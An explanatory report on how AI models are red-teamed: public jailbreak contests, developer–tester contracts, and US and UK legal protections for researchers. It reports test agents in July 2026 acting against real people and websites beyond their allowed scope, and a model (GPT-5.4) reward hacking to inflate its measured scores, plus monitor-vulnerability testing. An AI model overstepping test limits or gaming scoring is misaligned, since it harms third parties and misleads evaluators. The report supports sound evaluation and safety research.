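Access sometimes continues after a contest ends. Participants in the 2023 contest had to give up their laptops after their session, but the Arena's challenges stay open after the prize deadline, so people can keep attacking the same targets for practice.

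### What crowds and vetted testers find

Public contests are good at finding people whom no developer would have thought to hire. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But the size of the crowd matters less than the advertising implies. Gray Swan advertises more than 23,000 testers in *Test Safety at Scale*, but only 464 people took part in the prompt injection contest. In spring 2025, the five best participants each recorded 924 different successful attacks. If Gray Swan counted each of its 44 forbidden behaviours once for each of the 22 models, the maximum score was 968, so each of the five had elicited almost every behaviour from almost every model.

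Contests also allow comparisons between different developers' models, which a private engagement with one developer can't provide. In the spring 2025 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 1.5% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.5% against Meta's Llama 3.3. These rates depend partly on which models each participant chose to attack. For the later contest, Gray Swan gave the models different random names for each participant, so that people wouldn't all start with the same one.

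CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models in the competition. Researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models and found that attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Finding this pattern took many attacks on many models under the same rules. CAISI helped design the analysis and receives the contest data for its own evaluations.

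Participants in the public Arena face models with their safeguards on, so participants' failed attacks are weak evidence of what those models can do. Prizes also encourage attacks that people can repeat quickly, as the $50 bounties did in 2024.

Vetted testers with an unguarded model can measure its capabilities directly and work on subjects too dangerous for a public website. They may also be better suited to attacking today's AI agents. Fredrikson says this takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan recruits for its private work from the Arena's best performers, much as Humane Intelligence recruited from the NIST contest. A high score shows skill but not good intentions, so organisers still have to vet the people they recruit.

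It is hard to say how much more the private arenas find, because their participants can't talk about the work and Gray Swan has not published a comparison in which public and private participants attacked the same model. Its public contests produce research papers and leaderboards, but outsiders learn about a private arena only if the developer chooses to include the findings in a system card.

### Lifting bans for a crowd, and lifting filters

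An organiser can replace much of what bans do by expelling participants, limiting session length and recording every prompt. Because the model's refusals and filters still work, most attempts produce nothing dangerous. When an attempt succeeds, the developer learns about the jailbreak and can try to fix it before the secrecy period ends.

If the developer lifts the filters too, the organiser can act only after a dangerous answer has appeared. In the earlier invented example, a dishonest participant who made 20 attempts against the full product would have about a 4% chance of getting the harmful answer. With a helpful-only model and no filters, the same 20 attempts would almost certainly produce it, so a 50-minute limit, which helps with the full product, would hardly help here.

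The number of participants also matters. Suppose one person in a thousand would misuse such an answer. A random group of 20 people would have about a 2% chance of including at least one such person, and vetting should reduce that chance. For a crowd of 2,000, the chance would be about 86%. Nondisclosure agreements also get harder to enforce as the group grows, particularly when the organiser knows most participants only by username.

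A public contest would also benefit the developer less if the safeguards were removed, because a crowd is most useful for finding unexpected ways around them. A few specialists working through a fixed set of tasks can measure the model's capabilities.

Even a contest on a harmless topic, such as extracting film spoilers, carries risk if the model is unguarded, because the topic limits only what earns points. A participant could still ask about pathogens between challenges. A developer that wants a crowd to test for bias could relax the filters on offensive language and keep those on biology and hacking.

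OLMo is an open model, so anyone could already download it without WildGuard. Switching the filter off at DEF CON would have given a dishonest participant almost nothing new.

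## What the developer and the tester agree on

Participants in a public contest accept rules that the organiser has already settled with the developers. An organisation that tests an unreleased model, or a model with its filters off, usually signs its own contract with the developer. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, partly because their terms can be confidential. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025, and one excerpt includes such a confidentiality clause.

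### Model, settings and people

The developer and the tester have to agree on exactly what the developer will supply. METR (2026), which evaluates how well AI models work autonomously, received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It also received the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The guide matters because a model's score depends on its harness, the software around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the session grew. The score also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use. When AISI raised the limit on a similar exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A developer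 that caps a tester's free usage may therefore limit what the tester can find.

Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets. Testers want a fixed version, while developers want to be free to replace it. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the planned release, and for others without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and, if the access was inadequate, says so in its public report. This gives it some bargaining power, because developers know that readers may hear about a refusal. Anthropic's September 2026 rule on blocking classifiers may leave its testers less to negotiate.

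The contract should also name the people and accounts involved, so that the developer can exempt them from bans. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only researchers working on a model's evaluation can send it requests or read its answers, and they refer to the model by a codename. A short list of names reduces the risk of leaks, but a tester that can't replace someone who falls ill may lose much of a one-week test.

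### Permitted methods and incidents

The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people and websites during hacking tests, show how rules of engagement can fail. AISI had told its agents which simulated networks to attack and had named several systems as off limits. It had also given them internet access to download tools but, as OpenAI (2026) recounts, hadn't told them how they were allowed to use it, which AISI considers a possible cause. The security firm Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. A contract can address the first failure by spelling out what the agents may do, as well as what the people may do. Preventing the second requires someone to check that the test environment is isolated before the test starts.

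AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. OpenAI doesn't mention an agreed deadline for reporting. A developer wants to hear at once because other testers may be running the same model, while a tester wants time to find out what happened and whose model did it. They could agree on a brief notice within a day and a full account later.

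After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of a test, internet access and lowered safeguards, as well as its expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. These topics are most of what rules of engagement should cover, which suggests that OpenAI's earlier agreements left at least some of them vague.

### What counts as confidential

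OpenAI's excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include any non-public information about the company that the tester obtains while doing the work, as well as the tester's own work product. One excerpt lists OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. OpenAI applies this definition to each version of a model, as of the date the tester proposes to publish.

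Once OpenAI launches a model, its rule on unreleased models no longer covers results from the launch version. Results from helpful-only versions, which have relaxed safeguards, stay confidential after the launch because OpenAI doesn't release those versions of its commercial models. The developer therefore keeps control longest over the most informative measurements of what a model can do.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. It ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions that anyone can use. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't say which testers signed which wording.

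Sometimes a developer can answer a question without handing over the documents behind it. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This protected the internal results, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Testers also have secrets, chiefly their test questions. SecureBio forbids developers to train on these, withholds the answers to its private tests, and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't target individual questions. It also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares scores on these with scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the tasks that outsiders have seen, those tasks may have leaked.

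Confidentiality also affects what a tester's staff can say outside the test. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may describe a specific published result, but should avoid saying, for example, that no company is close to having some ability. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to a model, since people could work out from such denials which models it can access. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent some of the best-informed people from speaking freely in public debates about AI.

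### Who approves the report

Under OpenAI's clause on research publications, a tester may publish if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has given written approval. The tester needs this approval even if the text contains nothing confidential.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It also says non-disclosure agreements let it share material that testers would otherwise never see. Both reasons for review are fair, since a tester could accidentally describe how a filter works or mistake a fault in its own software for a weakness in the model. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to these grounds, set a deadline for an answer, or provide an appeal. A developer with this right could hold up a report until interest in the launch has passed, or ask for softer wording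 as a condition of approval.

What testers have published under such terms shows little sign of this. METR's report on GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, so the review didn't delay the report past the launch. Sato, of METR, said the cuts were some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. SecureBio published its DNA-screening result for the helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol, although that version was never public.

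A developer has less reason to object when a tester reports that its model is capable, which can make the product look impressive, than when the tester criticises its safeguards or reasoning. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Lawyers can judge what is confidential, but the communications team's involvement is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy.

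Anthropic has received harsher criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, even though Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version and commented on what Anthropic had removed for the public. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing passages at least get an outsider's opinion on the cuts. METR also published two versions of each review, with an appendix on the differences. The sabotage review is dated 12 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model it concerned. Nothing suggests that Anthropic caused the delay, but the criticism came too late to affect the launch.

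A developer can influence a report even without a right to approve it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents could operate inside the companies without permission. The companies couldn't veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they could redact their own information, and they could leave the study without anyone announcing it until they approved the use of that information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR also challenged relatively few redactions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

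Readers can't tell from the published reports how often developers suppress criticism, because a suppressed report leaves no trace. If testers write ten reports, four of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones, readers see eight reports, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%. David Relman's agreement with a chatbot's maker kept him from naming the product, which shows that contracts do sometimes prevent readers from learning what they most need to know. Developers could address the suspicion of suppression by publishing how many reports testers submitted, how many the developers approved, and how long the reviews took.

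### Payment

OpenAI pays its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses the arrangement in each report. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but uses access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

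SecureBio, like OpenAI, rules out payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most obvious kind of influence, but a paid tester may still hope for another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund instead, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, getting it started. A tester then wouldn't depend on any one developer for its fee. The fund would need managers who are independent of the Forum. Otherwise the developers, as a group, would still be choosing their own testers.

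A fund wouldn't remove the dependence on access. METR takes no money and still worried about its relations with the companies. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count a foundation grant as an evaluator's own resource, but free credits as only partly under its control because the provider can withdraw them. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval. It is still a useful warning to testers that negotiate hard over their fees but accept credits the developer can cancel at any time.

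### How long testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic has given some testers much less time. miclchen collected the dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". That November, AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and CAISI had a week, including at least two or three days of red teaming. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

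Some work in 2026 has been less hurried because it wasn't tied to a launch. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's study of the four companies had a four-week assessment window, and METR designed the study to be repeated periodically. But this work examines how companies use AI internally, so it can't replace testing a particular model before its public release.

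Developers have reasons to keep the testing window short. Staff have to supervise the test, a long one can delay the release, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the early results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, but think testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

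Setup and debugging take up a larger share of a short access period than of a long one. In a hypothetical example, a tester spends two days connecting its software and two more finding and fixing faulty runs. It can then complete 40 runs a day, divided equally among 20 tasks. Five days of access leave one day for testing, enough for two runs per task. Twenty days leave 16 days for testing, enough for 32 runs per task, so four times the access allows 16 times as many runs. If the model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, the tester has an 81% chance (0.9²) of never seeing it succeed in the short test and about a 3% chance (0.9³²) in the long one.

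If the tester can do the two days of setup on an earlier version of the model, they will have three of their five days with the final version left for testing. The chance of missing the ability then falls from 81% to 53%. Early access burdens the developer less than a later launch, so it seems reasonable to ask for when the release date is fixed.

### Attempts at standard terms

Three documents are meant to keep developers and testers from having to negotiate everything from scratch. AEF-1, a standard dated December 2025, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the forum's member companies do or have considered, and says that it doesn't prescribe standards. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 gives one developer's advice on how to run and report a test.

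| Subject | AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for the question being studied, with open-ended queries as a minimum | Only the minimum information necessary | Reasoning traces where needed, and advice on getting the best performance |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Depends on the risk, the model and the tester | No minimum, but reports should state the time used |
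| Payment | Covered by rules on conflicts of interest | Funding models left to future work | Not covered |
| Publication | Tester controls how it presents the results | Protocols for sharing findings left to future work | No publication rights, but a list of what reports should contain |

AEF-1 requires "sufficient" access and the Forum recommends the minimum necessary. These could be the same amount, but AEF-1 and the Forum differ over who decides how much that is. The Forum describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. AEF-1 starts from what the tester needs to support a conclusion, though Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which kind of access each type of test requires. Even for tests of underlying ability, the Forum suggests only that a version of the model with limited safety training may help.

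The sharpest conflict is over publication. SecureBio, which applies AEF-1, lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. It also discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. OpenAI's clause on written approval has no such limit. A tester could sign that clause and still follow AEF-1 in practice if OpenAI never used it to hide a result, but the tester's independence would then depend on OpenAI's restraint.

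OpenAI's playbook is strongest on the evidence a report should contain. It asks testers to state what claim they are testing, which safeguards were on, what budget they used and how they checked for misleading results. Those checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that the model had earned some of its successes through reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A developer and a tester who disagree about such cases could each honestly call the other's figure inaccurate, so they should settle the scoring rules before the test.

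OpenAI also asks people who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex. This is compatible with AEF-1 if the testers can add their own methods. But if a short testing window or a small budget limits them to the baseline, OpenAI has in effect chosen the method.

AEF-1 is the closest of the three to a set of contract terms, but Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the tester already has enough access to be assessed. A well-known evaluator can decline a bad offer and tell the public why, while a new one may have to accept it.

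### Terms for a ten-day test

Suppose a small security firm will test whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network. The developer will turn off the hacking filters but leave the trained refusals in place. The table lists invented terms for their agreement, which would fit on one page.

| Clause | Developer's request | Tester's request | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | A version it can replace at any time | The final version and a helpful-only one | One fixed version, with tools, reasoning setting and token budget listed. If the model changes before launch, the developer describes the changes. |
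| People and accounts | Three people it has approved | Any of the tester's staff | Six named people on test accounts. The tester can replace one at a day's notice. The developer won't ban or sue them for work within these terms. |
| Window | Five business days | Twenty | Ten, with setup on an earlier version beforehand. Outages on the developer's side extend the window. |
| Methods | A list of approved tasks | Free choice, with internet access | Free choice inside an isolated network. Both sides check the isolation and agree on scoring before day one. |
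| Data | Developer keeps everything | Developer keeps nothing | Developer keeps logs for 30 days, for security only, and never trains on them. Tester deletes working attack code after 90 days. |
| Confidentiality | Everything, with no end date | Listed trade secrets only | Anything marked confidential, for two years, and trade secrets for longer. The terms of the agreement are public. |
| Flaws in safeguards | Silence until fixed | Publication after 30 days | Tester reports serious flaws within two days and can describe them in general terms after 90. |
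| Incidents | Immediate notice | Notice after its own investigation | Tester stops the run, gives brief notice within 24 hours and a full account within ten business days. |
| Publication | Written approval | A courtesy copy for the developer | Developer has ten business days to mark confidential details and errors but can't remove findings. If it doesn't reply, the tester can publish after launch, or after six months if there is no launch. |
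| Payment | On acceptance of the report | In advance | A fixed fee, half before the test and half on the last day, whatever the result. The report discloses it. |
| Early termination | At any time, without announcement | Only for a serious breach | Either side can stop the test at once. The tester can publish the date and the reason given. |
| Return to normal | Access ends on day ten | Access continues for follow-up work | Keys expire on day ten, and the developer checks that the filters work again. If it disputes a result, it reopens access for two days. |

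The tester accepts much less certain results. On the earlier figures, with the two days of setup done beforehand, ten days leave eight for testing, or 16 runs per task. The chance of missing an ability that shows up once in ten attempts is then about 19%, compared with 3% for the full 20 days. Without a helpful-only model, the firm should also report any task the model refuses as untested, not as one the model can't do.

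The isolated network makes the test safer but less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. The firm can copy common tools into the network before the test, but it won't learn how well the model finds new tools.

The developer gives up its veto and some control over timing. If it abandons the model, the tester can still publish after six months and may reveal abilities the developer would rather not discuss. The 90-day limit on withholding flaws also carries a risk for the public, because a general description could help an attacker if the developer hasn't fixed the problem. A longer limit would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the pressure on the developer to fix flaws.

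Even on these terms, the public report may come out after the model launches. The firm may need a week to write its report, and the developer can then take ten business days to review it. If the developer launches the model the day after the test ends, people will have been using it for about three weeks by the time they can read the results. The firm can insist on giving the developer a private summary before launch, but it can't make the developer delay the launch.

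The last two clauses are a small burden on the developer and are worth the tester's effort. If a company can't leave silently, it has to consider how its departure will look. Having to allow a rerun whenever it disputes a result also gives it less reason to raise weak objections to findings it dislikes.

None of these terms stops the firm from softening its report in the hope of being invited back. The developer could reduce that temptation by committing to a second test before it sees the results of the first, but it would then have to use the same firm again even if the first test was poor.

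## Legal protection and its limits

The one-page agreement for a ten-day test includes a promise not to sue. Many testers who are protected from bans have no such promise. The developer has told its enforcement staff to leave their accounts alone, but it could still sue the testers, and it can't prevent prosecutors or other companies from taking legal action.

A graduate student who sends 300 jailbreak attempts over a weekend may be breaking her contract if the developer's terms of service forbid jailbreaking, even if the developer has exempted her account from bans. A court might treat the exemption as permission, particularly if the developer knew what she planned to do, but she could make that argument only after someone had sued her.

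### Three legal risks in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company can sue, though generally only if it lost at least $5,000 in a year.

Whether a jailbreak violates this law is unclear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter a part of a system that is off limits to them, not when they merely use the system for a forbidden purpose. The student has a valid account, so asking a forbidden question looks more like misuse than trespass. But the Court didn't decide whether a contract can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can, and a developer could argue that its filters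 are such a barrier. The student's position is much weaker if she opens a new account after the developer bans her, because the ban withdrew her permission to use the system at all.

The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) explains that section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Its best-known targets are people who break the copy protection on DVDs, but software is copyrighted too. Someone who hacks through a login page to reach a developer's program could violate section 1201 without pirating anything.

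Breach of contract is the simplest claim, since the developer only has to show that the student agreed to its terms and broke them. To recover much money, it would usually also have to show a loss, and the 300 conversations she paid for probably cost it little.

| Legal claim | What the developer would have to show | What its written authorisation changes |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The tester accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond it | The access is authorised, for the systems and methods the document covers |
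| Section 1201 | The tester circumvented an access control without the copyright owner's authority | The tester has that authority for software the developer owns, but not for other people's works |
| Breach of contract | The tester broke a term of the agreement | The term no longer applies to the approved test |

Authorisation protects a tester better than a promise not to sue, which binds only the company that makes it. Authorisation affects whether the tester broke the law at all, so it also helps against a prosecutor, who would have to prove that the access was unauthorised.

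### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charges under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before filing it. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

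Under the policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is also not enough by itself for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects this provision with the *Van Buren* ruling. It may be more useful to the graduate student than the provision on research, because the department defines research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this.

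The policy doesn't affect private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce state computer crime laws. The department can also change it without Congress. Its announcement is now in an online archive with a warning that the information may be outdated. Archiving the announcement didn't repeal the policy, which Cohen was still citing in January 2026, but a tester's lawyer should check the current version.

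### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the section will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and others asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research into other harmful outputs, and a group of academics including Longpre supported them.

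The Register recommended refusing the request in October 2024, and the Librarian did so. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) calls the research valuable and probably non-infringing. The Office refused because it doubted that section 1201 applied to the research at all. It examined three kinds of barrier:

- A login system does control access to a work. But a banned researcher who opens a new account with a valid password hasn't circumvented the login, even if she has broken the terms of service. Most district courts have taken this view of valid passwords.
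- Rate limits require users to hold back, not to supply a password or key. A program that waits and tries again is keeping within the limit.
- Trained refusals and filters let through an almost infinite variety of prompts, so they don't control access to the software. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other.

The Office also found that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problem, because companies could still close their accounts. It cited Longpre and colleagues, who wrote in a 2024 paper that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

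Supporters offered no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. They cited a study that left Baidu's chatbot out of its main tests because repeated jailbreaks led to suspensions, but its researchers hadn't said that the law deterred them. They also cited Reid Southen's work on Midjourney, but the Office noted that he opened two more accounts after his bans and finished the project.

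The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but thought a jailbreak that makes a model reveal its hidden system prompt could count as circumvention. It also gave more weight than the Office did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them.

The Office's reasoning helps testers more than its refusal to grant an exemption hurts them. A lawyer defending someone who wrote jailbreak prompts can now cite an official opinion that section 1201 probably doesn't cover such prompts. The Office also worried that an exemption would imply that researchers it didn't cover were breaking the law. However, the opinion is based on what the Office called a thin record, and courts don't have to follow it. The Office also made clear that it wasn't approving of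 researchers who evade bans, and the CFAA may still apply to them.

Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Office suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to apply again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. The current exemptions run until October 2027. The last round began 16 months before its decision, so the next would begin in mid-2026 on the same timetable. By early December 2026 there were no prominent reports of a new exemption request for AI research.

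### A legal safe harbor, line by line

A developer can reduce these risks without waiting for Congress by publishing a legal safe harbor. The model text by Longpre and colleagues begins with a promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow the company's rules of engagement. The word "threaten" matters because a lawyer's letter alone may stop a student who can't afford a lawyer.

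In the next line, the company promises to make no claim under the DMCA. Given the Copyright Office's view, this adds little for someone who only writes prompts, though it could help someone who extracts a system prompt. The protection would be stronger if the company also authorised the circumvention. Longpre and colleagues note that people who violate section 1201 wilfully and for private financial gain can face criminal charges, and a company's promise not to sue wouldn't bind the prosecutor. This could matter to testers who work for pay or prizes.

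For the CFAA, the model text does use the stronger form. The company says it considers the research "authorized" under the act and similar state laws. It also waives conflicting restrictions in its terms of use, but only for research under the policy. The student could jailbreak the model, but any ban in the terms on using its answers to build a competing product would still apply.

In the last line, the company promises that if someone else brings legal action against the researcher, it will make it known that she acted in good faith. This might get her a helpful letter to show the court. Longpre and colleagues' abstract refers to "indemnifying" research, which normally means covering someone's losses, but their model text doesn't promise any money.

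In return, researchers accept the same duties as under the technical safe harbor. The confidentiality period is usually 90 days. Researchers who come across other people's data must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Longpre and 33 co-authors published another proposal in March 2025. Its central promise, as Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, is that the developer will not take legal action if there is no evidence that a researcher broke the rules of engagement. This is clearer than the 2024 text about what happens when the facts are uncertain, because the developer needs evidence of a violation before it acts and the researcher doesn't have to prove that she complied.

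Under the 2025 proposal, researchers who find a flaw that affects several companies' models would fill in a standard report, and a new coordination centre would send it to every affected developer. Legal protection would still depend on each developer offering its own safe harbor. If the student tries one jailbreak on models from five developers and only four have promised not to sue, the fifth could still sue.

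HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. Companies that adopt it grant the exemption from terms of service described earlier. They also promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and support researchers against third-party claims. These promises closely follow the 2024 text.

The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A shop that builds a customer service bot on another company's model could authorise tests of its own software, but the model's developer could still object to attacks on the model. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, says that adopting the framework doesn't change which systems a testing programme covers. A tester who sees the badge on a company's page should still check the programme's list of covered systems.

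### Who judges good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies remove such clauses. Otherwise, the legal protection of a researcher whose findings embarrass a company would depend on that company's opinion of her motives.

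HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide this alone. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices and standards. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively unless there is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case HackerOne reasons that the safe harbor never applied. A company that regrets its promise could claim this exception.

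Neither HackerOne's guide nor the 2024 model text names an arbitrator. If the developer and the researcher can't agree, a court may have to decide, and the researcher may have to pay for a lawyer even if she wins. The developer could avoid much of this by naming an outside arbitrator before the test and paying the fee.

### Security flaws, safety flaws and who has promised what

A promise to protect security research may not cover someone who tests whether a model ranks job applicants by race, because such bias doesn't involve a break-in. The case is clearer when hidden text in an email makes an AI agent send a stranger the user's passwords, which is plainly a security flaw. IBM (2025), for example, defines the research it protects as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability".

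NTIA suggested reading the existing copyright exemption for security research broadly enough to include biased or discriminatory outputs. The Copyright Office declined, partly because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system operator's authorisation, and uninvited testers of hosted models have neither. The 2024 and 2025 proposals avoid the problem by explicitly covering safety flaws. HackerOne offers separate safe harbors for security and AI research. New programmes get the security safe harbor by default, but companies must opt in to the AI one.

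Leading developers have promised much less than these texts ask for. OpenAI went furthest when it extended its legal safe harbor in 2024 to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and others, in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found the scope ambiguous. Cohere made no explicit legal promise to people who tested its API.

On its disclosure page, OpenAI now invites good-faith security research and refers readers to its bug bounty rules for details. The page contains no safe harbor clause, so an academic who wants to rely on the 2024 promise should ask OpenAI in writing whether that promise still covers the planned test.

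Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover tests of its models. HackerOne's launch announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

### What a developer cannot waive

A developer can authorise access to its own systems, but it can't waive other people's rights. If a tester gets a model to reproduce a novel, the novelist may have a copyright claim. If the test exposes a customer's data, the customer may have a claim too.

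GitHub's bug bounty rules partly protect researchers from lawsuits by affected third parties. Before GitHub gives a third party details of a flaw, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit not to sue. It also needs the researcher's written permission to share a name or email address. These rules prevent the researcher's own report from leading to a lawsuit, but they don't help if the third party discovers the test some other way.

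A developer can't stop a criminal prosecution either. Its authorisation may defeat a hacking charge, which depends on lack of permission, but some laws forbid certain material no matter who agreed to its creation. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for such material can be illegal in some jurisdictions even during red teaming, particularly with image and video generators. Someone testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children might commit a crime if it does.

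Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for this kind of testing, possibly by statute. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting designated AI companies and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. Until a country has such a law, testers there should measure refusals without generating the image, for example by blocking the image generator and recording only whether the model tried to call it.

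Saving text can also be an offence under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which prohibits collecting or recording, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to someone preparing a terrorist act. The law expressly recognises academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. An employee of a private testing firm who saves a model's bomb-making instructions would have to rely on the general "reasonable excuse" wording, so a contract describing the test's purpose would be useful evidence.

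### State, British and European law

US states passed several laws on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, but these add little protection for testers. Disclose.io, which promotes standard protections for security researchers, examined ten measures in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the measures are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that none of the ten creates a new offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for security research that uses AI.

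The laws could still affect such research indirectly. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, which gives developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. The California law and others like it apply to disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, far more harm than any authorised test would cause. Disclose.io infers that developers will filter for abilities that could lead to such a disaster, which would also affect ordinary security work. However, developers already refused many requests that looked like hacking before the laws existed.

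Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is the most helpful to researchers because it applies only when someone gains access without authorisation or beyond what the owner granted. An authorised test therefore isn't a cyberattack under that law. But the law doesn't require developers to allow such tests, so they can still block them.

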